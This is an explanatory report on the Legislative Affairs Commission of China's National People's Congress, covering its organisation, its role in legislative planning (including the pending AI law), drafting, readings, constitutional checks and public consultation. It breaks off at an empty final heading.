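# The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National People's Congress: structure, drafting role and legislative planning

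## What is the Legislative Affairs Commission, and how is it organised?

The Legislative Affairs Commission (LAC; 法制工作委员会, or 法工委 for short) is the permanent legal staff of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's national legislature. Its lawyers compile the plans that determine which national laws the legislature will take up, draft some of those laws, and prepare revisions to nearly all of them between rounds of debate. They also check lower-ranking rules against national law and the Constitution. The Commission has no vote and cannot introduce a bill. The public knows few of its staff by name, and the Chinese scholar Lu Qunxing has called them "invisible legislators". Fan (2018) borrowed the phrase for *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"*, a profile based on Chinese legal scholarship and interviews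 with three Commission employees, which its editors last revised in July 2025.

### The institutions around the Commission

The National People's Congress (NPC) has almost 3,000 delegates and meets in full session for around ten days each March. It is constitutionally the highest organ of state power. It can amend the Constitution, fill the top state offices, approve the budget and pass the most important statutes, known in the Constitution as "basic laws". It has never voted down anything on its agenda, according to the *FAQs* published by NPC Observer, a research site.

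Detailed law-making falls to the Standing Committee, which the NPC elects from among its own delegates for the same five-year term. The present term runs until March 2028 and began with 175 members. Most members serve part-time, and the committee usually meets for only a few days every two months, but it passes the great majority of national laws. In 2025 it considered 40 drafts of laws, interpretations and decisions and adopted 24 of them, according to *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. According to Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026), the session that closed on 6 November 2026, with 154 members present, passed four new or rewritten laws and amended fifteen others. It also removed the minister of industry and information technology and approved an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation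 Organization.

The boundary between the full NPC's power to legislate and the Standing Committee's is hard to draw. The usual test is whether a statute is a "basic law", but 钱 (2022), in *全国人大常委会宪法地位的历史变迁与体系展开*, a study of the Standing Committee's constitutional position, argues that this test often fails in practice. 钱 proposes that the Standing Committee follow the NPC's judgment wherever a law involves a major choice of values, and legislate freely elsewhere. The boundary matters less for the Commission than one might expect. Under current practice, even laws passed by the full NPC start out in the Standing Committee, so the same staff work on both kinds.

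The Council of Chairpersons directs the Standing Committee's work. It consists of the chairperson (currently Zhao Leji), the vice-chairpersons and the secretary-general, sixteen people at the start of this term. The Council sets the length of each session, drafts its agenda, and decides whether a bill goes first to a committee or straight to the members and whether it is ready for a vote. It also adopts the legislative plans. On 4 November 2026, two days before the session above closed, the Council heard reports on the four laws and the package of fifteen amendments, reviewed the revised drafts and sent them back to the session (Xinhua, *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations*, 2026), which passed them all.

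Xin Chunying, who chairs the Constitution and Law Committee (CLC) and is a former deputy director of the Commission, reported to the Council on one of those bills, a law on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors (彭, 2026, *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议*, *People's Daily*). The CLC is one of the NPC's ten special committees, whose members are all NPC delegates. Each committee covers a field such as finance, foreign affairs or the environment, but only the CLC considers every draft law, whatever the subject. The other nine send it their comments, and it alone may then submit a revised text, a task that Chinese law calls "unified deliberation" (统一审议).

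Until 2018 the CLC was called the Law Committee. The *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2018), dated 22 June, transferred the old committee's duties to the CLC and added constitutional ones, including work on interpreting the Constitution and checking drafts against it. In July 2025 Fan's editors counted nineteen members, eleven of them full-time. Unlike the other special committees, the CLC has no support staff of its own and relies on the Commission's.

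Many bills come from outside the legislature, above all from the State Council, China's cabinet. Its ministries write drafts, and its Ministry of Justice vets them. In *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目*, 齐 (2026) reports a vice-minister's statement at a press conference that the ministry had finished vetting 37 legislative projects that year by mid-September. Bills on finance and road traffic safety had gone to the Standing Committee. Regulations on subjects such as the housing provident fund had taken effect without going there, because the State Council can issue administrative regulations itself.

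The Legislation Law sets the rules for law-making and is the main source of the Commission's statutory duties. The NPC passed it in 2000 and amended it in 2015 and again on 13 March 2023. It refers about two dozen times to the Standing Committee's "working body", which in the context of law-making means the Commission. The Standing Committee's five-year plan for 1998 to 2003, later reprinted in 全国人大常委会 (2006), had assigned the Commission to work on both the Legislation Law and the Contract Law.

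### From 1979 to the present

The Commission is older than both the Legislation Law and the present Constitution of 1982. In February 1979 the Standing Committee set up a "legal affairs commission" (法制委员会) to help rebuild the legal system after the Cultural Revolution. Peng Zhen, one of the main architects of modern Chinese law, headed it and later chaired the Standing Committee from 1983 to 1988. Xi Zhongxun, Xi Jinping's father, took over the commission in 1981.

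The commission had a staff of 80, many of whom later became state leaders or prominent scholars, and it drafted seven bills in about three months. They were the Criminal Law, the Criminal Procedure Law, organic laws for the courts, for the procuratorates (the state prosecution service) and for local congresses and governments, an election law, and a law on joint ventures between Chinese and foreign companies. Most of these laws dealt with the basic workings of the state. The commission worked quickly partly because its staff were talented and partly because the Communist Party leadership gave it unusual freedom to draft laws without coming back for instructions.

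On 10 December 1982 the National People's Congress (1982) promulgated its Organic Law, which allowed the Standing Committee to create "working commissions" when it needed them. In September 1983 the Standing Committee used that power to give the Commission its present form, renaming it 法制工作委员会. The added characters, 工作, mean "work" or "working" and mark the Commission as a body that does work for another institution. The official English name, which uses "affairs", does not convey this.

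For nearly four decades, the Organic Law did not mention the Commission by name. In March 2021, the National People's Congress (2021) amended Article 28 to name the Legislative Affairs Commission and the Budgetary Affairs Commission as examples of working bodies. According to Fan's profile, this gave the Commission a more enduring status. It is a modest gain, because the Standing Committee still establishes such bodies "as needed" under the article, which lists none of the Commission's duties.

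### The eleven offices

The 1979 commission had three units: a Law Office, a Policy Research Office and an Administrative Office. Its successor began in 1983 with five units and had eleven as of July 2025. Six of the eleven cover fields of law, one covers the Constitution, and four have functional tasks.

| Office | Founded | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Law | 1983 | Field of law |
| Economic Law | 1983 | Field of law |
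| Civil Law | 1987 | Field of law |
| State Law | 2004 | Field of law |
| Administrative Law | 2004 | Field of law |
| Social Law | 2011 | Field of law |
| Constitution | 2018 | Constitution |
| Administrative Office | 1983 | Functional |
| Research Office | 1983 | Functional |
| Recording and Reviewing Regulations | 2004 | Functional |
| Legislative Planning | 2007 | Functional |

Part of this growth came from specialisation, as China passed more statutes on more subjects and the Commission needed people who knew each area well. In 1979 one Law Office handled everything. By 1983 criminal law and economic law had their own units, while civil law shared one with state law, which covers how public institutions are set up and elected. Civil law got a separate office in 1987, state law and administrative law each got one in 2004, and social law, which includes areas such as labour and social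 security, got one in 2011.

The remaining offices were added more for new tasks than for new subjects. In 2004 the Commission opened an office for recording and review, the system under which it checks the regulations and judicial interpretations that other state bodies file with the Standing Committee. The Legislative Planning Office followed in 2007, just after the Commission took on the drafting of the Standing Committee's legislative plans. The Office for Constitution was set up in October 2018 to help the CLC with the constitutional duties it had taken on a few months earlier. In each case the work formally belongs to the Standing Committee or the CLC, and the Commission supplied the staff. The structure has been steady since then, and NPC Observer's June 2023 chart shows the same eleven offices.

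The newest office's work can be quite modest. In 2023, when the Standing Committee was about to revise its members' 1993 code of conduct, the office wrote an opinion on the draft, 全国人大常委会法工委宪法室's *关于《全国人民代表大会常务委员会组成人员守则（修订草案）》合宪性涉宪性问题研究意见* (2024). The opinion starts from Article 78 of the Constitution, under which statutes govern the organisation and procedure of the NPC and its Standing Committee. It then reviews the laws that implement that article and presents the code as self-imposed rules that help the Standing Committee exercise its constitutional powers.

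The Research Office gained a public role in mid-2019, when the Commission set up a spokespersons' office inside it with the approval of the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. The first press conference took place on 21 August that year. The heads of the Research Office and the Legislative Planning Office have shared the job of spokesperson. In April 2026, Commission spokesman Shi Chunfeng described the year's legislative agenda to the press shortly before it was published, according to China Daily's *Focus on laws related to foreign affairs* (2026).

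### Staff and leadership

No official count of the staff exists. A 2008 report put it at around 170, which would have made the Commission the largest agency under the Standing Committee. The figure of more than 200 comes from three employees interviewed by NPC Observer's researchers: one from the Office for State Law and one from the Office for Administrative Law in 2014, and one from the Office for Economic Law in 2020. The two figures are consistent with steady growth, but the newer one relies on a few insiders' accounts, the latest of which is six years old. The Commission's employees work full-time and, if the newer figure is roughly right, outnumber the Standing Committee's members.

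The evidence on their training is also indirect. Advertised jobs generally require a law degree, often a postgraduate one. In 2023 the office for recording and review required at least a master's degree in law, and the offices for civil law and social law required a master's in their own fields. Provincial legislatures also have legislative affairs commissions, and in 2013 Lu found that most of their staff had solid legal training. Fan infers that the same is probably true in Beijing, which seems a safe guess.

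A director and four deputy directors led the Commission as of July 2025. The Standing Committee appoints and removes them on the recommendation of its chairperson. The director has the rank of a minister. Shen Chunyao became director in 2017 and still held the post on 17 November 2026, when he addressed a meeting on local legislation in Ganzhou, according to 法治日报's *全国人大常委会法工委召开部分省（区、市）地方立法工作交流会* (2026). Officials from twelve of the Commission's provincial counterparts also spoke there. Huang Wei, identified as a deputy director in 冯 and 齐's *开创法治中国建设新局面*, presented the year's law-making programme at a government press conference in May 2026.

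The director is usually also a member of the Standing Committee and a vice-chair of the CLC, and Shen held both seats in July 2025. Two of the four deputy directors at that time also sat on both bodies. The same person can therefore work on a bill at several stages. Shen, for example, runs the staff who prepare its revisions, helps to lead the committee that formally adopts them, and votes on the result. The Organic Law bars Standing Committee members from holding office in administrative, supervisory, judicial or prosecuting organs, but the Commission is none of these, so its director can sit on the Standing Committee. Everyone else on the staff is an unelected civil servant.

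### Legal status

The standard account of the Commission's legal status comes from the late Cai Dingjian, a leading authority on the NPC. Cai classed it as a "working body" (工作机构), in contrast to "functional bodies" such as the legislature itself, which exercise public power in their own right. A working body is only "semi-functional". It serves the functional bodies and may carry out certain tasks assigned to it by statute, but it cannot issue binding documents or orders in its own name. The Standing Committee has four other working bodies: the Budgetary Affairs Commission, the Deputy Affairs Commission (which deals with NPC delegates) and the two committees on the Basic Laws of Hong Kong and Macao.

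On this view, nothing the Commission does should have legal effect outside the legislature. Fan's profile accepts this for law-making, where the Commission always exerts its influence through another body. It finds the view harder to sustain only in recording and review, where other state organs have in practice followed the Commission's opinions although no law requires them to.

The limit is clearest in the rules on who may submit a bill to the Standing Committee. Article 29 of the Organic Law gives this right to the Council of Chairpersons, any special committee, and any ten or more Standing Committee members acting together. Outside the legislature, the State Council, the country's highest court, its highest prosecuting body, the National Commission of Supervision and the Central Military Commission also have the right. The Legislative Affairs Commission does not, so the Council of Chairpersons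 has to submit the laws that the Commission drafts. These drafts make up almost all the bills that the Council of Chairpersons submits.

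## How does the Commission help decide which laws are written?

The Commission cannot submit a bill, but it writes the plans that the Standing Committee uses to set its agenda. The agenda has little room because sessions are short and ministries, courts and NPC committees all want time for their projects. The Commission's influence depends on who else has to agree to the plans and how closely the legislature follows them.

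### What the law requires

The Commission drafts the three kinds of legislative plan set out in Article 56 of the Legislation Law. A five-year plan (立法规划) covers one term of the Standing Committee, and an annual plan (年度立法计划) covers a calendar year. A special plan (专项立法计划) covers a particular theme and can change the agenda during a term. Before choosing projects, the Commission must study the bills and suggestions of NPC delegates, seek opinions widely and assess the proposed projects. The Council of Chairpersons adopts and publishes each plan. The Commission then presses the responsible bodies to carry it out, to the extent the Standing Committee asks.

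Under the article, planners should choose projects according to the needs of economic and social development and of "democracy and the rule of law", a standard that would exclude very little. The real selection happens in the Commission's internal procedures and the political approvals that follow.

Each Standing Committee has adopted a five-year plan since 1993, and the Legislation Law as amended in 2015 already provided for five-year and annual plans. The 2023 amendment added special plans. Wang Chen (2023), a vice-chairperson of the Standing Committee who presented the draft to the NPC, described this as writing existing practice into law. During the session, delegates proposed another addition, noting that the Party leadership had repeatedly asked for more legislation in "key, emerging and foreign-related" areas. The CLC agreed to make this a requirement for choosing projects. The amendment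 changed the planners' priorities more than their authority, because the Commission still drafts the plans and the Council still adopts them.

A new Article 55 also calls for more systematic and coordinated law-making. The five-year plan that followed in September 2023 has eleven pairs of closely related projects for the legislature to consider together, such as the laws on bidding and on government procurement. The previous plan had three, according to NPC Observer (2023). Pairing reduces the risk that the two laws will overlap or conflict.

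### How a proposal gets into a plan

According to Fan, the Commission's internal guidelines tell staff to prepare a five-year legislative plan by gathering proposals, evaluating them and ranking those that remain. Annual plans follow a shorter version of the same process. Proposals come from central Party and state bodies, provincial congresses, the semi-official China Law Society, delegates and scholars. Members of the public can send theirs through local "legislative outreach offices". The staff also search policy documents and delegates' submissions for more.

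Anyone proposing a law must argue that it is necessary and feasible. Institutions, unlike individuals, must also describe its main contents, explain how it would fit with existing laws, name the bodies that would draft and submit it, and give a timetable. Their proposals are probably easier to schedule because they already specify a drafter and a timetable.

A proposal can seem necessary but not yet be feasible. Delegates submitted 268 bills at the NPC's 2025 session, and the special committees that handled them asked the relevant ministries for their views. Changhao Wei collected some of the answers in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*. One bill would have promoted the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other aircraft flying below 1,000 metres. Regulators agreed with it in principle but said that the industry was still experimenting and that no other country had mature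 experience to draw on. The committee in charge recommended further research.

If the parties concerned broadly agree about a project, the Commission can include it or reject it straight away. If they are divided over an important one, the guidelines require another round of assessment with them before a decision. For example, the ministries of finance and agriculture called a proposed law on agricultural insurance very necessary and thought the time was right, while the national financial regulator thought it was too early. The NPC's agriculture committee sided with the ministries and promised to push for projects on "agricultural protection and promotion" in the 2026 plan. The plan included that phrase, but only as a topic for preparation, and didn't name a specific law.

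In the last step, the Commission sorts the remaining projects by urgency and readiness. Category I of a five-year plan contains drafts that are fairly ready and should reach the legislature during the term. Category II drafts need more work and will go forward when conditions allow. Category III lists subjects that still need study. The 2023 plan has 79 projects in Category I, 51 in Category II and about a dozen subjects in Category III.

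A former deputy director of the Commission told Fan's team that planning was an "iterative" process of balancing competing interests. Banks were among the powerful interests. Outside events could also reorder the list. When China joined the World Trade Organization, intellectual property laws had to move up.

The Legislation Law mentions only one approval, by the Council of Chairpersons, but Party rules add an earlier one. The Standing Committee has a Party Group, made up of leading Communist Party members within the institution. Under the group's rules, the Party's central leadership must approve a five-year plan before it goes to the Council, while the Party Group approves annual and special plans. An official report on constitutional enforcement, summarised by NPC Observer (2024), called five-year plans "master blueprints" and an important means of Party leadership. The Commission's ranking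 is therefore formally a recommendation, and outsiders cannot tell how often the leaders change it because the approvals happen in private.

### The plan for 2026

The Council of Chairpersons approved the current annual plan, 全国人大常委会 (2026), in principle on 24 December 2025 and revised it on 20 April 2026. The plan became public on 11 May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). The plans for the two previous years, 全国人大常委会 (2024) and 全国人大常委会 (2025), also went to the Council in December and April. The April revision lets the planners take account of the NPC's March session, and in 2026 they marked three bills, including an environmental code, as already passed.

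Those three are among fifteen bills that the Standing Committee began considering before 2026. Another nineteen are due for the first of what are normally three readings. The 2025 plan gave a target month for each unfinished bill, but the 2026 plan gives none.

The preparatory list comes below these and names 22 laws and four broader topics. Under it, "the parties concerned" are asked to hurry with research and drafting, with no requirement to submit anything by the end of the year, and the Standing Committee will consider the results as circumstances allow.

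The plan also has a catch-all clause that allows the Standing Committee to schedule any law or decision it needs to carry out Party decisions on deeper reform, technology-driven growth, military modernisation, national security or foreign-related law. The clause names no bills, so a new project in any of these fields can go ahead without a change to the plan. The underlying rule, set out in the 2025 plan, is that planners should promptly add any project that the Party's central leadership proposes.

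The State Council released its own plan on the same day. Article 73 of the Legislation Law says that the bills in the cabinet's plan should "link up" with the Standing Committee's plans, but the cabinet intended to submit six bills for which the Standing Committee had scheduled no reading. China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), a translation, lists fourteen bills that the cabinet intended to submit during the year. Eight are among the Standing Committee's nineteen first readings. Five, including a revision of the Lawyers Law, are only on its preparatory list. The last, an amendment to the National Defense Mobilization Law, was a preparatory project in 2025 but is not named in the Standing Committee's 2026 plan, although the catch-all clause would cover it.

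### How closely results follow the plans

Zhao Leji, the Standing Committee's chairperson, has called the five-year plan "aspirational and guiding in nature" and open to adjustment. On average, the previous two legislatures considered about 75% of Category I projects and 25% of Category II projects, according to NPC Observer's analysis. These figures include bills that did not pass.

For a closer check, the table compares the 2025 plan with the 2026 plan and with the *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026), the annual report to the NPC.

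| Status in the 2025 plan | Number | Result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing bills | 14 | 13 passed |
| Bills due for a first reading | 23 | 17 submitted |
| Laws named on the preparatory list | 22 | 4 submitted |

A bill that has already had a reading is therefore very likely to pass on schedule. The one exception was the Financial Stability Law. The State Council submitted it before September 2023, and planners expected it back in August 2025, but it was still on the continuing list in 2026.

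The six bills that missed their first reading were a general finance law and revisions of the laws on the central bank, bidding, agriculture, road traffic safety and state compensation. Five were listed again for first reading in the 2026 plan, while the state compensation bill moved down to the preparatory list. Justice minister He Rong presented the road traffic bill to the Standing Committee on 25 August 2026, as 张 (2026) reported in *People's Daily*. The finance bill had also reached the Standing Committee by mid-September.

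Preparatory projects can also move ahead of scheduled ones. Bills on state-owned assets, healthcare security, the Antarctic and trademarks all reached the Standing Committee in 2025, although that year's plan listed them only as preparatory projects. The legislature also revised the Environmental Protection Tax Law that year, though the plan does not name it. The closest item in the plan is a preparatory topic on "fiscal and tax systems". The plan was thus a good guide to what would happen to scheduled bills, but less reliable about which other bills might come up.

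The Commission often cannot control delays because other bodies write most of the drafts. The 2023 five-year plan, translated by NPC Observer, assigns each of its 130 named projects to a body that will submit it or lead the drafting. The State Council is responsible, alone or with others, for 89 of them. The Council of Chairpersons, whose bills the Commission usually drafts, has only 13. One of those 13 is the late state compensation bill, so the Commission itself may have been behind schedule. Of the other five late bills in 2025, four were the State Council's and one was the NPC agriculture committee's.

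A project can also drop out of the legislative plan while it is waiting for action by the State Council. In October 2021 the Standing Committee authorised the State Council to run property tax trials for at least five years. The trials had not begun by September 2023, and the planned Real Estate Tax Law was missing from the new five-year plan.

The Commission has the most discretion over projects that nobody powerful is pushing or blocking. It can judge whether they are ready, choose their category and wording, and remind a slow ministry of its deadline. It cannot make a ministry agree or keep out a project that the Party leadership wants.

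### The proposed AI law

The previous five-year plan treated AI as a Category III subject, which meant it needed more study. On 6 June 2023 the State Council went further with a plan for that year that included preparing a draft Artificial Intelligence Law for submission to the Standing Committee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023*.

Three months later, the Standing Committee's new five-year plan did not include an AI law among its 130 named projects. AI appears only in the catch-all clause at the end of Category I, under which the Standing Committee will schedule laws "at the appropriate time" if they are needed to carry out Party decisions in fields including "the healthy development of artificial intelligence". NPC Observer read this as giving an AI law the same priority as a Category I project but no guarantee of a bill. A named project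 also has a body responsible for it, but no body has been assigned an AI law, so the Commission has no particular drafter to press.

Delegates repeatedly proposed an AI law. Official replies to their 2023 proposals on AI had been published by the time of NPC Observer's *January 2024* (2024), but the committees' reports on the 2025 bills contained no meaningful update, according to Wei. In its March 2025 work report, the Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation, China Daily reported. Zhao's report a year later contained much the same promise. It listed more than twenty laws that the Standing Committee would write or revise in 2026, but its only commitment on AI was to "strengthen legislative research". Standing Committee member Xu Anbiao told 环球时报 (2026) that AI legislation was a difficult problem worldwide and had to balance regulation with protection.

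The annual plans have also changed little on AI. The 2025 and 2026 plans both list the "healthy development of artificial intelligence" as a preparatory topic, but neither names an AI bill. The topic appeared alongside unlawful behaviour online in 2025 and online violence in 2026.

In the preface to its May 2026 plan, the State Council promises to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, which is stronger than a promise of research. However, the plan does not include an AI law among its fourteen bills for submission or its 28 further drafts in preparation, although the State Council had named one in 2023. The State Council also promises in the preface to improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses of AI, so "comprehensive legislation" could mean a single statute, a group of laws, or both. MLex's *China State Council puts AI,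 cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) summarised the commitments in similar terms.

Later statements made a single statute look more likely. On 31 July 2026 Jiang Yi, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Council's planning agency, said the NDRC would speed up the legislative process for an "AI Law" (钛媒体, 2026). Jiang also called for systems to monitor AI risks and respond to emergencies (IT之家, 2026). In early November, 新京报 quoted Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice as saying that AI-related legislation should go ahead (陈, 2026).

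The most detailed statement came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology. Wang promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation to serve as the main framework, with further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. China still had no AI-specific national law then, as 覃 (2026) noted in the business magazine Caixin. Caixin's report gives no drafter or date for the legislation.

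Wang's wording may matter because Article 57 of the Legislation Law lets the Commission or a special committee organise the drafting of important laws that are "comprehensive", "foundational" and of overall significance. An AI law of the kind Wang described would arguably qualify, so the Commission could lead the drafting without waiting for a ministry. The law would still need the Party leadership's support and a formal sponsor.

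The next scheduled opportunity is the annual plan for 2027. If the Council of Chairpersons follows the pattern of the past three years, it will approve that plan in principle in December 2026 and revise it in April 2027. It will be the last plan for a full year before the current Standing Committee's term ends in March 2028.

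## What does the Commission do to a bill between drafting and the vote?

Once a project is in a legislative plan, the Commission is involved in both drafting the bill and the Standing Committee's review, which normally takes three sessions.

### Drafting

According to Fan, the Commission mainly drafts "basic laws", such as the Civil Code, and updates to them. It also helps when a Communist Party body leads the drafting. For example, it wrote the Patriotic Education Law with the Party's Central Propaganda Department. In other cases a Party body writes the text and the Commission turns it into a bill, as it did with the Central Organization Department's 2018 revision of the Civil Servants Law.

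Party departments cannot submit bills either, so the Council of Chairpersons submits all of these bills. In November 2026 the Council submitted an amendment to the Criminal Procedure Law, according to the Commission's preview of the session. The Criminal Procedure Law is a basic law, so the Commission probably drafted the amendment.

The 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law shows how the Commission prepares a major bill. Wang Chen told the NPC that the Commission started work in early 2022. Its staff went through Party decisions and delegates' proposals, met officials and scholars, visited local legislatures and circulated a draft to central departments, provinces and universities. In September Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, that approved the main points in principle. The NPC's Standing Committee did not consider the bill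 until a month later.

Article 57 of the Legislation Law requires the Commission and the relevant special committees to take part early when another body is drafting a bill. This lets the Commission's lawyers raise problems before a ministry has settled on its text. The sponsor must later submit an explanation of why the law is needed and feasible, what it contains, and how the drafters dealt with major disagreements.

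### The three readings

Members normally receive a bill at least seven days before a session. At the first reading the sponsor explains it to the full Standing Committee, and members then discuss it in small groups. The sponsor has to send people to listen and answer questions. The special committee responsible for the subject also reviews the bill and circulates its comments.

After the session, the Commission collects the members' comments and sends the draft to NPC delegates in the relevant field, local legislatures, government departments and experts. Technical questions require a meeting with experts. If a serious disagreement needs a hearing, the affected groups must be heard. The Commission sorts the feedback, passes it to the CLC and the other committees concerned, and recommends changes.

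At the second reading the CLC reports on its revisions and the main issues, and the groups discuss the new draft. The Commission then repeats its work for the third reading, when the CLC reports on the results of the deliberation. Before that report, the Commission may assess whether the main rules are workable, whether the timing is right and what problems the law might cause.

The CLC makes the last changes within days, revising the third draft in response to the groups' comments before the Council of Chairpersons puts the final text to a vote. For a 2025 revision of the law on minor public-order offences, NPC Observer lists a CLC report on 24 June, a report on final changes on 26 June and the presidential order publishing the law on 27 June. A law needs the support of more than half of all Standing Committee members, including absent ones. The Council can also arrange a separate vote on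 an important clause that divides members.

### Unified deliberation

Only the CLC conducts unified deliberation, so a Standing Committee member can ask for a change in a group discussion but has no formal way to put an amendment to a vote. The CLC must explain important disagreements in its report and tell a special committee if it rejects that committee's advice. If special committees disagree on an important point, the matter goes to the Council of Chairpersons.

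The CLC is a small committee with a heavy workload and no staff of its own, so it relies on the Commission to summarise opinions and recommend amendments. On the morning of 25 August 2026, its leaders reported on eight bills, on subjects from farmland to bankruptcy, according to 法治日报.

The Legislation Law tasks the Commission with condensing comments on a bill, but not with recommending amendments. That role appears in the Commission's official profile on the NPC's website. In practice the two tasks are hard to separate, because anyone who condenses hundreds of comments has to decide which ones matter and what they would mean for the text. Critics worry that this lets the staff filter opinions.

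The committee can work very quickly with this support. NPC delegates discussed the Legislation Law amendment on the morning of 7 March 2023, and the CLC met that evening to review their comments. Its report the next day proposed sixteen changes, eight of them substantive. Delegates discussed the new version that afternoon, and the CLC met again in the evening. It could hardly have kept to this timetable without staff who already knew the text.

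### Shorter and longer routes

A bill can go to a vote after two readings if the parties concerned broadly agree, or after one if it also deals with a fairly narrow matter or amends only part of a law. The Standing Committee usually passes packages of amendments after one reading, according to *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (Wan, 2026), a guide by the director of the NPC's library. The fifteen amendments passed on 6 November 2026, for example, had reached the Standing Committee only that week.

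Difficult bills can take more than three readings. Wan notes that the Standing Committee considered the securities bill five times and the administrative compulsion bill six times. The property bill went through seven rounds before it reached the full NPC.

At a second reading, a "report on revisions" from the CLC normally means that another reading will follow, while a "report on the results of deliberation" suggests that the bill is ready for a vote. The 2022 amendment to the Standing Committee's own rules of procedure, which the Commission drafted, received a report on the results of deliberation at its second and final reading, according to NPC Observer's *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of the National People’s Congress*.

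The 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law changed three parts of the procedure:

| Subject | 2015 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional questions | No express duty to explain them | The sponsor and the CLC must address any that arise |
| Vote after one reading | For narrow bills or partial amendments with broad agreement | Also available in an emergency |
| Bills stalled for two years | The Council of Chairpersons reports to the Standing Committee and deliberation ends | The Council may end deliberation or extend it |

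The emergency rule is the most controversial change. Analysts feared it would further reduce public debate and scrutiny, according to Firstpost's *China approves changes to speed up 'emergency' laws* (2023), which drew on a Reuters report. The law does not define an emergency. Wang Chen said the rule applies to any bill on the agenda, but the law's wording could also be read as limiting it to narrow bills and partial amendments.

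The analysts' concern is reasonable because the Standing Committee publishes a bill for comment only after the session that considers it. If the bill passes at that session, the public cannot comment on it through the legislature beforehand. This was already true of bills that passed after one reading, but those needed broad agreement. In an emergency, even a disputed bill could pass after one reading.

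A bill counts as stalled if serious disagreement about whether the law is necessary or feasible has held up deliberation for two years, or if the Council has put off a vote and the bill has not returned to the agenda for two years. The Council used to have to let such a bill lapse. It can now keep the bill from lapsing while the sponsor and opponents negotiate.

### Checking drafts against the Constitution

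Explaining constitutional questions was already a practice before it became a legal duty. Officials say they have checked the constitutionality of every bill since March 2018. The Commission's Office for Constitution prepares an opinion, which is presented to the Commission's leaders when they discuss the draft and to the CLC during unified deliberation. Legislators sometimes receive a copy. This check matters because China has no formal constitutional review of statutes after they pass.

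One of the earliest known examples concerned the Foreign Investment Law of 2019, which covers investment by foreign "natural persons, enterprises, or other organizations". Article 18 of the Constitution allows investment by foreign enterprises, individuals and "other economic organizations", which leaves out non-economic organisations. After the law passed, the Office for Constitution published a defence of the broader wording. It argued that Article 18 reflected conditions in 1982 and was meant to open China to the outside world. In the Office's view, the meaning of Article 18 had broadened as China took in more foreign investment, so the law did not have to repeat its exact words.

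The three-child policy raised a more obvious problem. Article 25 of the Constitution says the state promotes "family planning", which in 1982 meant the one-child policy. In July 2021, following a Party decision, the State Council proposed amending the Population and Family Planning Law to allow three children and encourage births. Some people asked whether the new policy was still "family planning".

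The Commission argued that the birth policy bill was constitutional. In its opinion, it traced how birth policy had changed and concluded that the constitutional wording was "inclusive and adaptable" enough to cover different policies at different times. Legislators received the opinion while considering the bill, apparently for the first time in the Standing Committee's history. In its own report, the CLC repeated the Commission's conclusion that the changes conformed to the "provisions and spirit" of the Constitution.

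In both cases the Commission read the Constitution in a way that fitted the bill, which seems to be typical. The legal scholar Huang Mingtao, whose work Fan summarises, found that such reviews cite the Constitution more often than they decide whether a specific provision complies with it. They have also helped bills pass more often than they have obstructed them, and may not have obstructed any.

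The evidence is limited, though. The Commission had released only twelve opinions by July 2025, probably a small share of the total, and most of them did not deal with a specific dispute. If its lawyers persuaded a ministry to drop an unconstitutional clause before the first reading, outsiders would probably never find out.

### Public comments

The Standing Committee has published the first draft of almost every bill for comment since April 2008, and since 2013 it has also published later drafts that are not final. The Council of Chairpersons can decide not to publish a draft. The comment period is generally at least thirty days. After each round, the Commission sorts the comments into an internal brief for the CLC and Standing Committee members, who do not receive the original comments.

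The public gets a much shorter summary, which a Commission spokesperson usually gives at a press conference a few days before each session. It includes the number of comments and their main themes. Since December 2022 the spokesperson has also named some of the people, delegates and local outreach offices whose suggestions were useful. On 21 August 2026, spokesperson Huang Haihua covered ten bills.

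These press conferences have given people a few extra days to learn what is in a new draft before legislators discuss it. They are less useful for pressuring officials, because most of the questions appear to be arranged beforehand, and by July 2025 no overseas news organisation had asked one since October 2019. They have also largely replaced those the Standing Committee used to hold after its sessions, where officials routinely announced the vote counts on new laws.

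Occasionally a spokesperson responds to a demand that the legislature will not grant. In 2019 the spokespersons twice acknowledged comments in favour of same-sex marriage, while ruling out its legalisation in the near future.

The clearest case of a bill changing after public criticism is the revision of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which covers offences too minor to count as crimes. The first draft, published in September 2023, would have punished clothing or speech considered harmful to "the spirit of the Chinese people" or hurtful to their feelings. After a strong backlash, the Commission's spokespersons' office issued a statement on 11 September welcoming comments and promising to study them carefully. Almost 126,000 comments had arrived by the end of the month, and later drafts omitted the wording.

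Public opposition was very probably decisive, because the Commission responded to it while the consultation was still open. It is harder to know how much the formal comments added to the online criticism. The number of comments was also exceptional; two bills in 2026 each received fewer than 2,000 through the NPC's website.

The same law later showed a weakness in the process. Its second draft, in June 2024, provided for sealing the records of offences committed by minors. A year later the third draft extended this to offenders of all ages, as Caixin's *China’s Top Legislature Proposes Sealing All Records of Minor Offenses* (2025) reported. The Standing Committee passed the law three days after receiving that draft, so the public was not consulted on the wider rule.

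Few people seem to have noticed the article on sealing minor-offense records until late November 2025, about a month before the law took effect, when many objected online that it would also hide records of drug use. The Commission replied that until then it had received no differing opinions on the article since its publication, according to City News Service's *China clarifies sealing of minor offense records under revised law* (2025). But the article was published only after the law had passed. NPC Observer's *What the Controversy Over Sealing Petty-Offense Records Says About Public Engagement* (2025) rejected accusations that the legislature had broken its procedures, but found flaws in how it consults and informs the public. One is that a major change can first appear in the final draft, when it is too late for public comment.

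### Two laws passed in 2026

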